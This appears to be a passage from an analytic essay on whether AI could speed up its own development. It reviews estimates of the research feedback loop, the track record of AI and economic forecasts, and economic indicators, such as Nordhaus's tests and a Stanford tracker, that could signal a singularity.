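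Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on complete research projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering. The papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

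Two projects are a very small sample, authors may judge the work harshly when someone else answers their question, and both companies have since released stronger models. Still, the pattern is consistent with METR's finding in November that none of the evaluations designed by AI models was useful to its staff. Agents can build and run an experiment much more reliably than they can decide what would make it convincing. This is compatible with the 64% in Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, because making one good decision is easier than making every decision in a project well enough for an expert to accept the result.

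### An estimate of the loop's strength

Cunningham and colleagues try to put these pieces together. The equation assumed that research effort doubles when AI becomes twice as efficient, which would be true only if AI did all the work. They estimate how much effort actually rises, and treat the strength of the loop as a product of three numbers:

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\times u\times c.$$

The loop sustains itself if the product is greater than 1. The first number is the return to research. They set it to 1, because both the efficiency of AI training methods and the effort that went into them had been growing about threefold a year. The last number, $c$, is about 6.5, which means that a doubling of efficiency raises a model's score on Epoch's index by about 4.5 points. The middle number, $u$, is the proportional gain in research productivity from one extra point. With the other two values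 fixed, it has to be at least

$$\frac{1}{6.5}\approx0.15.$$

Each point on the index would therefore have to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside Claude Code in February 2025. If researchers gained nothing from AI then and are four times as productive now, their productivity has risen by about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling AI's efficiency raises research effort by about 48%, short of the 100% required. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but is probably getting stronger.

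They call the calculation rough, and one of the inputs matters more than their summary suggests. They assume that training efficiency triples each year, but they also list a 2026 estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI of a tenfold improvement. They consider the fourfold gain in productivity very likely to be too high, and a METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Putting these values into their formula gives quite different answers.

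| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Loop strength if staff are 4 times as productive | Loop strength if staff are twice as productive |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| Tenfold | 1.18 | 0.59 |

Only the combination of the two most favourable values passes the threshold. Even that combination would probably fall below it if research effort has grown faster than assumed, which is likely after the surge in agents at OpenAI. The conclusion that the loop is too weak today therefore looks sound, though a better measurement could overturn it. The averages also cover more than a year, during which the most recent models probably helped much more per point than the earlier ones.

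### Whether it could become strong enough

In a paper from late October, Tadepalli asks where the trend leads instead of how strong the loop is now. He objects that the standard equation treats many weak researchers as equal to one strong one. Taken literally, it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks, so AI can progress by learning to do more of them or by using less computing power on those it has already learned.

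A self-sustaining loop requires AI both to become cheaper to run and to learn new tasks, and the slower of the two sets the pace. If AI only becomes cheaper to run, the tasks that still need people limit progress. If it only learns new tasks, the same computers have to cover more work, so fewer AI systems can work on each task.

He finds that AI is probably learning new tasks fast enough, with a score of 3.45 where anything above 1 is sufficient. Efficiency is much closer to the threshold. It has been growing by about 0.92 a year on a logarithmic scale, against 0.86 for research effort, so its score is

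$$\frac{0.92}{0.86}\approx1.07.$$

Both scores are very uncertain. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. It depends on ranges that he chose, and the model leaves out the computing needed for experiments, which may be the most important bottleneck. The high score for learning new tasks also relies on METR's time horizons and assumes that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that people still do. That assumption is hard to believe if agents fail at judging research for reasons unrelated to how long a task takes.

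Tadepalli and Cunningham et al. can both be right, since a feedback loop that is too weak to sustain itself when AI does a quarter of the research could sustain itself when AI does nearly all of it. They also agree that we lack a good estimate of how fast AI becomes more efficient. Existing estimates range from about 1.1 to 10 times a year, and in Tadepalli's simulations this number accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs together. The AI companies have the best data on it.

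Even a loop that passes the threshold might not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of model training that it is good at and then stalls on the rest. If a piece of software already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, for example, research can at most double its speed. According to the companies' system cards, models already beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but they often fail at complex debugging.

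The acceleration could also be narrow. The loop only requires AI that is good at improving AI, and such a system could advance very quickly in programming and mathematics while remaining mediocre at work whose results are hard to check. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration. It would change little in hospitals or courts at first. Its effect there could grow if the system discovered how to build models that learn a new job from a few examples, as people do, because AI could then acquire the skills it now lacks much more easily.

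## How earlier forecasts turned out

People have been making forecasts about AI for more than sixty years, and the claim that AI will soon speed up its own development is another one. It helps to score predictions of what machines could do separately from predictions of the effects, because a forecaster can be right about one and badly wrong about the other.

### Two early predictions

In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work that a person can do. When his deadline passed in 1985, computers still couldn't hold a conversation or clean a kitchen. Simon's prediction was about capability rather than jobs. He expected far too much of the technology, so the effects that such machines would have had on work didn't occur either.

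Kurzweil's economic forecasts are a better test of predicted effects. In a 2001 essay, he argued that the US economy could safely grow by more than 3.5% a year and that technology would keep pushing the rate up. He also expected recessions to be shallow and short. People often cite his 2005 book, but according to *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the American think tank FAI, the book only repeated World Bank forecasts of global growth, which were high partly because China and India were catching up with richer countries.

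From 2002 to 2024, US growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, early in the housing boom, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. The recession that began about seven years after Kurzweil's essay was the deepest since the Great Depression. Kurzweil left the paragraph with the growth claim out of later reprints. In 2021, Nordhaus used a wider set of tests to look for an economic singularity and also found little sign of one.

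In a 2024 book, Kurzweil explained the missing growth by saying that GDP leaves out most of the value of free digital services. He cited an estimate that the time Americans spent on Facebook was worth about $230 billion a year at the minimum wage, while the company's US revenue was about $8 billion. People probably do get more value from such services than GDP measures, but this doesn't make the 2001 claim correct, because that claim was about GDP itself.

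### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a more careful exercise in 2022. It put 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics to 169 people. Some were experts in these subjects and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the results for the 38 questions whose answers are known.

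Four of these concerned what AI could do. Three were about how well language models would score on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcome.

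| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Superforecasters, who have the best forecasting records, underestimated AI progress by more than experts did. Both groups were too optimistic about two other technologies, so they weren't simply cautious about all technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 30 times as much as they actually did. These technologies need factories and equipment, whereas an AI laboratory can raise a test score by training a better model.

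Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. On average, neither group's members beat a rule that assumed the current trend would continue. Accuracy was also unrelated to forecasters' beliefs about catastrophes later in the century, so a good record of forecasting AI test results is little help in deciding whose long-run forecasts to trust.

### A panel that events overtook

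In June 2025 the institute began asking a fixed panel every month for forecasts about AI. The panel's 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff at AI companies and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

Late in 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed but before the 2026 deadline, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

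The experts' error looks smaller when counted in problems rather than percentages. A reader commenting on the institute's post points out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the experts' forecast of 14% amounts to about two. Earlier models had solved one each, but together they had solved three different problems. The experts' forecast was still too low, but a difference of three problems on such a short test is weak evidence of how far off they were.

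Something similar happened with METR's time horizons. In spring 2026 the panel predicted how long a software task a model would, by the end of the year, be able to complete 80% of the time. Experts gave a median of 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

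Mathematics surprised the panel most. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance below 30%. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof ten months after Murphy and colleagues published these figures. If the yearly chance $h$ had been constant over 15 years, a 60% total would imply

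$$1-(1-h)^{15}=0.6,\qquad h\approx 6\%.$$

Most experts probably expected the yearly chance to rise as AI improved, which would make the chance in the first year even lower. One event can't prove a 60% forecast wrong, but this one came much earlier than the forecast suggests.

### What 421 enthusiasts expected of 2025

The institute's panels mix people with very different views of AI, but a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, mostly reached people who expected AI to advance quickly. Half of its 421 respondents thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, the respondents forecast what would happen by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

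| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is an expert's level) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
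| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The respondents' forecasts of test scores were good on the whole, and the one furthest off was again too low. Their revenue forecasts were more surprising. Although they were some of the most optimistic people about AI, they expected only about half the revenue the companies were earning by the end of the year. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

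### AI 2027 and the people who graded it

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the best-known detailed forecast of a rapid takeoff. It describes, in steps of a few months, a scenario in which AI takes over coding, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence during 2027. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project. He made a similar forecast in 2021, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history of the following four years. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, helped write *AI 2027*, so he isn't an independent judge.

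AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the group's own numerical predictions for 2025 with what happened. It gave each prediction a pace, where 1 means the world moved as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. If the scenario had an indicator gaining ten points in six months and the gain took nine months, the pace would be about 0.67. It then sorted the predictions into categories and averaged the categories, which gave between 58% and 66%, or roughly 65%, of the predicted pace.

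The result depends on the method of averaging. A simple average of the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which had grown mostly as expected. To its credit, the team chose the method that made its scenario look worse, because it didn't want one subject to dominate.

The accuracy of individual forecasts varied a lot. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue was about $20 billion at the end of the year, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. The company's value reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted.

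Two other items show why self-grading is a weak test. The team's first published chart of coding time horizons contained an error. Progress ran at 66% of the pace predicted in that chart, but at 104% of the pace the team says its model should have shown. The other item is uplift, or how much AI speeds up research on AI software. Nobody can measure this well, so the team compared its new estimate with its old one. When METR's first trial found that AI slowed programmers down, the team concluded that it had set its starting value for early 2025 too high. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project says it now puts uplift in late 2025 at about the level it had previously estimated for early 2025. In another reply, to a critical review in the newsletter Second Thoughts, the project says that uplift's very low score mostly reflects this revision to the starting value.

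In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and got 70% to 90%, with 75% as its working figure. The team had also changed the list of predictions, so this doesn't necessarily mean that the world had begun to catch up with the scenario. It dropped the old predictions about computing power and benchmarks, including the failed one for SWE-bench, and split uplift into two items. It also admitted clear misses. Public concern about AI had not risen in the survey it was using, and China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, which the scenario had predicted would happen in mid-2026.

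If progress runs at 75% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, AI would fully automate coding at the leading company in mid-2027. That assumes the later, more speculative steps are delayed by the same proportion as the early ones. The predictions graded so far cover only the period before AI is supposed to take over AI research, so even a perfect score would be little evidence about what happens afterwards. The scenario was also faster than some of its authors expected. Eli Lifland, one of them, gave 2030 as his median date for a superhuman coder.

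The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, has also graded 69 of its own predictions, counting 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. These totals measure accuracy but don't show whether the misses predicted change too fast or too slow. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay "Situational Awareness" predicted AGI by 2027. An outside grader's two-year scorecard, *Situational Awareness* (2026), rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track and one, that openly available models would fade away, as clearly wrong. It leaves four open or ungraded.

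### Dates that did not move closer

The AI Futures Project's forecasts for the arrival of advanced AI moved later during 2025, and by August 2026 they had moved only slightly earlier again. This suggests that forecasters do not always underestimate the pace of AI progress, because if they did, their dates should have moved earlier each year.

The dates on Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from the public, also have not moved steadily closer. In January 2026, FAI gave the site's date for "strong AGI" as 2033. In late July, the site's own list of questions showed a median of October 2032 for the first general AI system. By 4 September, the median had slipped four months to February 2033, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog. Forecasters therefore still expected general AI at about the same date after a year in which models greatly exceeded expectations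 on mathematics and coding.

Metaculus also asks about "weakly general AI", a single system that passes several tests, including a conversation test and a classic video game. The forecast date in the July list was August 2028. A date like this can move later even while AI improves quickly, because laboratories have little reason to build one system that passes exactly those tests.

Forecasts differ in large part because they define AGI differently. The median expert on the institute's panel expects AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. Under the panel's definition, AGI must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. Someone could find the 2026 models astonishing and still expect AGI in this sense to take decades.

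### What economists expect from rapid progress

None of these questions covers how large an effect better AI would have on the economy. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked people how likely fast AI progress was and, separately, what would happen to the economy if it came. From October 2025 to February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 27 people from AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

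Everyone considered three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It does years of research in months or days, outperforms every freelance software engineer and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. A capability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people today, but the scenarios don't specify how widely people use it.

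On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario a 12.6% chance, and the public gave it 18.1%. The table shows each group's median forecast for annual US growth, first with all scenarios taken into account and then assuming rapid progress.

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, if rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, if rapid |
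|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists' overall median forecast is barely above the 2.4% average growth of the previous five years, though most official and private forecasters expect only about 2%. Even if AI outperforms people at most work, the economists' median forecast is for less growth than the US averaged from 1951 to 1973, which is far from an economic singularity. The extra percentage point of growth in their rapid scenario would still make the economy about 25% larger by 2050 than in their overall forecast.

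The reason they gave most often was slow diffusion, citing electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mentioned an ageing population, falling immigration, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), reports that some doubted a rich country could sustain growth of 10% or more, because none ever has. Others thought very capable AI could even reduce growth, by causing social unrest or leading many people to stop working.

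The most optimistic respondents replied that scientific breakthroughs would outweigh all of this. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, economists outside the survey whom Karger and colleagues cite, have made the argument in more detail. They give about even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour. They extend the feedback loop in AI research to the whole economy, with AI helping to create both new ideas and more machines.

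The weak-links model gives these critics some support, since it implies that output could double if AI did half of all tasks for free. Spread over 25 years, a doubling would add about 2.8 percentage points a year and bring growth to a little over 5%, close to the forecast from the AI industry and policy group. AI in the survey's rapid scenario is as cheap as a person, not free, so the gain would be smaller at first. Still, economists' forecast of at most one extra percentage point of growth suggests that they expect either very slow adoption or persistent bottlenecks in the remaining work. They are also much less certain about growth in the rapid scenario, where their typical 80% range for the late 2040s runs from 1% to 7%.

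Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that economists and AI researchers disagree mainly about how capable AI will become, and much less about what capable AI would do. Karger and colleagues found the opposite for long-run forecasts, where most disagreement was about effects. A rough calculation shows why the probability of rapid progress matters so little to the economists' numbers. Rapid progress would raise their growth forecast for this decade by 0.8 points, and they give it a 14% chance, so it adds only about

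$$0.14\times0.8\approx0.11$$

points to expected growth. Doubling their probability would add another 0.11. Raising the economists' forecast substantially would therefore take evidence about what happens once firms have very capable AI, which no benchmark can provide.

Only 121 of the 4,866 invited experts remained in the final analysis, which limits how reliable the results are. Adjusting the economists' answers for experience and region changed little, but economists willing to spend about eight hours on a survey about AI may differ from their peers in other ways. Participants also saw historical figures before they answered, which may have pulled their forecasts towards those figures.

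### Too slow on capability, too fast on effects

Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's version of a popular view, that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. A related claim is that forecasters usually underestimate how fast capabilities improve and overestimate how fast the effects follow.

The first half has fair support in recent surveys. The tournament, the 2025 survey and the question about hard coding problems provide ten resolved forecasts of test or contest results. If errors of under five percentage points count as correct, forecasters were too low on seven, right on two and too high on one. If errors in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven among the eight misses would happen by chance about 7% of the time. But the ten results aren't independent,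 since the same few advances in training raised most of the scores. Simon's prediction and the SWE-bench score that *AI 2027* expected both overestimated progress.

The choice of questions also makes forecasts more likely to turn out too low. Organisers tend to pick tests on which AI still does badly, because a test that models have nearly mastered leaves little to predict. The best score so far can never fall, so a forecast of a modest rise can be only slightly too high but far too low. Short-term questions also resolve first, and 134 of the tournament's 172 questions are still open, including most of those about the wider world.

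The evidence for the second half, that people expect economic effects too soon, is much thinner. Forecasters overestimated public concern in both the 2025 survey and *AI 2027*, which also predicted that OpenAI's value would rise sooner than it did. Kurzweil overestimated economic growth. But forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue in both the survey and *AI 2027*, by a wide margin in the survey, and revenue reflects real use more closely than share prices or opinion polls do. Of these six forecasts, only Kurzweil's was about economic output, and none was about employment or productivity. The claim therefore rests largely on old predictions by a few famous enthusiasts.

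Better tests are on their way, because many forecasts about effects come due around 2030.

| Question | Median forecast for 2030 | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| US growth, average for 2025 to 2029 | 2.5% (economists) | 2.4% |
| US adults working or looking for work | 61% (economists) | 62.6% |
| US working hours that involve generative AI | 18% (expert panel) | 4.1% |
| AI's share of US electricity | 7% (expert panel) | About 1% |
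| Self-driving share of US ride-hailing trips | 20% (expert panel) | Not given |

One early reading suggests that the forecast for working hours may be too low. To rise from 4.1% in late 2024 to 18% at the end of 2030, the share would have to grow by about 27% a year. By mid-2025 it had already grown by 39%, to 5.7%.

Forecasts about self-driving cars can be checked sooner. The panel's median expert expects the cars to carry 7.3% of ride-hailing trips in 2027, while a superforecaster interviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* expects 2.2%. He thinks one accident and the regulations that followed could set their growth back by a year. Musk's forecast should also resolve soon, because around the start of 2026 he predicted double-digit economic growth within 12 to 18 months, or by about the middle of 2027.

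### Whether anyone asked about the singularity

None of these surveys asked whether a singularity had begun, though some came close. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot study with the institute on what would happen if AI automated AI research and compressed years of progress into months. The rapid scenario also includes research at that speed, but it describes 2030, not the present.

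The institute also put a version of the scenario question to its expert panel, asking what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance that the scenario would happen, but the two are different, because someone who is certain that progress will be moderate may still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. The institute changed its wording after critics pointed this out, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

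The panel's ratings of AI's eventual importance are probably the closest substitute. They use a scale by the statistician Nate Silver on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. In spring 2026, experts gave AI, on average, a 35% chance of being at level 8 by 2040, a 24% chance of being at level 9 and an 11% chance of being at level 10. Experts who had also answered in summer 2025 raised their average rating from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people in both groups still thought AI was more likely to be as important as electricity than as important as the rise of humans.

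## Indicators that separate self-accelerating growth from gradual diffusion

Only measurements, not forecasts of AI's importance, can show whether an economic singularity has begun. Many of the obvious measurements would also rise under gradual diffusion, at least for a while. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021) set out the best-known tests, and a Stanford research group has updated a modified version of them every month since June 2026.

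### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus models an economy with two inputs. Labour grows slowly, while information capital, such as computers and software, improves every year. The outcome depends on $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution from the weak-links model. Here, $\sigma$ measures how easily companies can replace labour with information capital.

If $\sigma$ is below 1, labour is a bottleneck that better computers can't remove, and growth per person eventually falls to zero. If $\sigma$ is exactly 1, growth settles at a steady rate. If it is above 1, companies keep replacing labour until almost all income goes to the owners of capital. From then on, output grows at the rate

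$$g_t=h+s\,\frac{Y_T}{K_T}\,e^{h(t-T)},$$

where $h$ is the yearly improvement in information capital and $s$ is the share of output that people invest. $Y_T/K_T$ is output per unit of capital at date $T$, when capital has taken over. The last term grows exponentially, so the growth rate keeps rising. It is still finite at every date, as in Ord's example of growth that speeds up without ever becoming vertical.

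In the 2017 version of his paper, Nordhaus simulates this case with $\sigma=1.25$ and information capital that improves by 10% a year. Growth exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. Wages also soar, even though labour's share of income shrinks, because total income grows very fast.

Some arithmetic shows why the change takes so long. In a model of this kind, the ratio of capital income to labour income is proportional to

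$$\left(\frac{AK}{L}\right)^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma},$$

where $AK$ is capital adjusted for quality and $L$ is labour. With $\sigma=1.25$ the exponent is only 0.2. For capital's share of income to rise from 40% to 80%, the ratio has to grow sixfold, which takes $6^5$, or nearly 7,800, times as much effective capital per worker. With $\sigma=2$, 36 times as much would be enough. The timing therefore depends heavily on a number that economists can't measure precisely.

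Nordhaus derives six tests from the model. The results in the table are from the 2017 version.

| What should happen | Why | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $\sigma$ is above 1 | Otherwise labour limits growth | Ambiguous: close to 1 |
| Productivity growth rises | Rising growth is what the singularity consists of | Negative: it peaked in the 1950s |
| Capital's share of income rises | Information capital replaces labour | Positive: up by almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 |
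| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Information capital accumulates rapidly | Negative: the ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | It improves faster than buildings or vehicles | Positive, but slow |
| Productivity accelerates outside the computer industry | Improvements that statisticians miss in computers should appear in the industries that use them | Negative |

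These tests would give different amounts of warning. An elasticity above 1 is a condition for the singularity, so it should hold long before growth takes off. The shares of capital should then rise for decades. Productivity growth is a late sign, and it is ambiguous because many other things can raise it.

Nordhaus defines the singularity as the point when economic growth exceeds 20% a year. In his simulation, this happens when capital's share of income passes 80%. If the trend he measured continued, the United States would reach that share around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would need more than a century to become as dominant.

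The introduction to the published paper gives the "tentative conclusion" that "the Singularity is not near", and adds that the tests can give early warning. According to a forum discussion, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, the published version also looks at wages and the price of capital. If a singularity were approaching, wage growth should accelerate and capital should become very cheap, but wage growth was slowing and the cost of capital other than computers was falling only slowly.

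Nordhaus's finding of no acceleration in the years he studied is harder to dispute than his forecast. He calls extending these trends a "primitive exercise", and a straight line will put the date too late if the process is accelerating, which is the possibility he set out to test. One participant in the forum discussion also objects that he relies on fairly little data and strong assumptions about how technology works.

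### The twelve series of the Transformation Tracker

The Stanford group is the Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs. On 10 June 2026, the lab launched a set of indicators that includes the Transformation Tracker. The lab uses the tracker to look for a change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution but in a far shorter time (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *Tracking the economic singularity*, 2026).

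The lab kept three of Nordhaus's tests: productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information capital. It dropped the elasticity of substitution because timely estimates are hard to produce and interpret. It also dropped the ratio of capital to output because it is unclear in theory which way the ratio should move. It may rise at first if companies build a lot of equipment before automation raises output, but should fall later as each machine produces more and more.

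The third test it dropped concerns productivity growth that official accounts leave out. Nobody measures this growth regularly, but the lab plans to add a measure from another of its projects. Spence doubts that official statistics will capture the change, but according to Khanna, he thinks AI could still widen wealth inequality. If Spence is right, a rising share of income for capital may be easier to see than a rise in productivity.

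The lab then added series on output, interest rates, supply chains and energy, which brought the total to twelve.

| Series | Reading on 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral |
| TFP growth | Neutral |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild |
| Capital's share of income | Strong |
| Capital's share along the supply chain, electronics | Neutral |
| Capital's share along the supply chain, highest of any sector | Neutral |
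| Information equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild |
| Software as a share of software and research capital | Mild |
| Software and research as a share of business capital | Strong |
| Growth in primary energy consumption | Neutral |
| Growth in electricity generation | Mild |

The two supply-chain series measure the share of each dollar spent on a product that goes to owners of capital after every supplier has paid its workers. Suppose a company sells a device for $100, pays $36 in wages, keeps $24 as a return on its machines and spends $40 on parts. If the suppliers divide their $40 equally between workers and capital, capital receives $24 plus $20, or 44% of the price. A figure of 100% would mean that machines could build more machines without paid labour at any stage, which is the physical version of the feedback loop in AI research. The July figures show no movement in that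 direction. The share for electronics is flat or falling slightly, and the highest share for any sector is below its peak from earlier this century.

### How the tracker scores a series

Whether a reading is "mild" or "strong" depends on how unusual the series looks compared with its own past, which the lab determines in six steps.

1. It converts each share $p$ to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A share can't pass 100%, but the converted number has no upper or lower limit, so the lab can treat it like a growth rate.
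2. It fits a straight-line trend to data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997:
$$x_t=a+bt+u_t,\qquad u_t=\phi_1u_{t-1}+\dots+\phi_pu_{t-p}+\varepsilon_t.$$
Here $u_t$ is the distance from the trend. It depends on earlier distances, because an unusual year often affects the next one, and on a new random shock, $\varepsilon_t$.
3. It uses this model to generate many artificial histories and fits the model again to each one. The differences between the results show how wrong the first estimate could be.
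4. From each new fit, it simulates values for the years after 2019. It centres them on the trend's value in 2010 and does not let the trend continue beyond that year.
5. It averages the real data over one year and compares the result with one-year averages of the simulated data.
6. It calls the evidence strong if the real figure is at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations, and mild from the 80th percentile up to the 95th. At or below the 20th percentile, the series counts as evidence against a transformation. Anything else is neutral.

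In July, six series were neutral, four gave mild evidence of a transformation, two gave strong evidence, and none counted against one. The lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". This carries some weight because Brynjolfsson has argued that AI is already raising productivity, yet his lab found no break in either measure of productivity.

The thresholds can produce false alarms by chance. If nothing had changed since 2010 and the twelve series were independent, the chance of at least one strong reading would be $1-0.95^{12}$, or 46%. The chance of two or more would be about 12%, and the chance of six or more mild or strong readings about 2%. However, the series aren't independent, since three of them describe overlapping parts of the capital stock. Some were also rising well before 2019, and the fourth step makes those look unusual even if nothing new has happened to them.

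### Why the strong readings say little about AI

Suppose a share rose by 0.3 percentage points a year from 1997 and typically strayed 1.5 points from its trend. The threshold for strong evidence would be $1.645\times1.5\approx2.5$ points above the 2010 level. If the share kept to this trend, it would pass that threshold after about eight years, in 2018, before ChatGPT was released. By 2026 it would be 4.8 points above its 2010 level and would look like very strong evidence, even though its trend had not changed.

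Both strong series fit this description. The lab says capital's share of income "continues its historical upward trend", and describes the share of software and research the same way. Nordhaus had already found both patterns in data that ended by 2015. He also cited researchers who suspected that housing and measurement problems explained much of the rise in capital's share.

The lab deliberately chose a method in which a falling series has to recover before it counts as evidence of a transformation, while a series that was already rising counts if it keeps rising. This makes sense for testing whether the economy is moving towards one in which capital does nearly all the work, since a slow trend could eventually get there. Extending the old trend and checking whether the share has risen above it would be a better test of whether AI has changed anything.

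The mild readings are also easy to explain without a singularity. Information equipment has only recovered to a share it last had in the early 2000s, and no singularity followed then. A boom in data centres would increase electricity generation whether or not AI ever speeds up its own development. The real interest rate went from neutral in the lab's launch edition to mild by July, but the lab's comment on it didn't change, so it had probably only just crossed the threshold for mild.

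### What interest rates could reveal

Most of these series measure what has already happened. Interest rates could move years earlier, because they depend on what people expect. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish developed this argument, and the Stanford lab cites it as a reason to track the real (inflation-adjusted) interest rate.

Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has less reason to save today, so borrowers have to offer more interest. In the standard model of saving,

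$$r\approx\rho+\theta g.$$

Here $r$ is the real interest rate, $\rho$ measures impatience, $g$ is the growth people expect in their consumption, and $\theta$ measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as a person gets richer. If $\rho$ is 1% and $\theta$ is 1, expected growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and expected growth of 10% gives 11%. Expecting a catastrophe would also raise interest rates, because people who think AI will kill them soon have little reason to save. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab adds that more productive machines would raise rates too, by increasing the return on investment.

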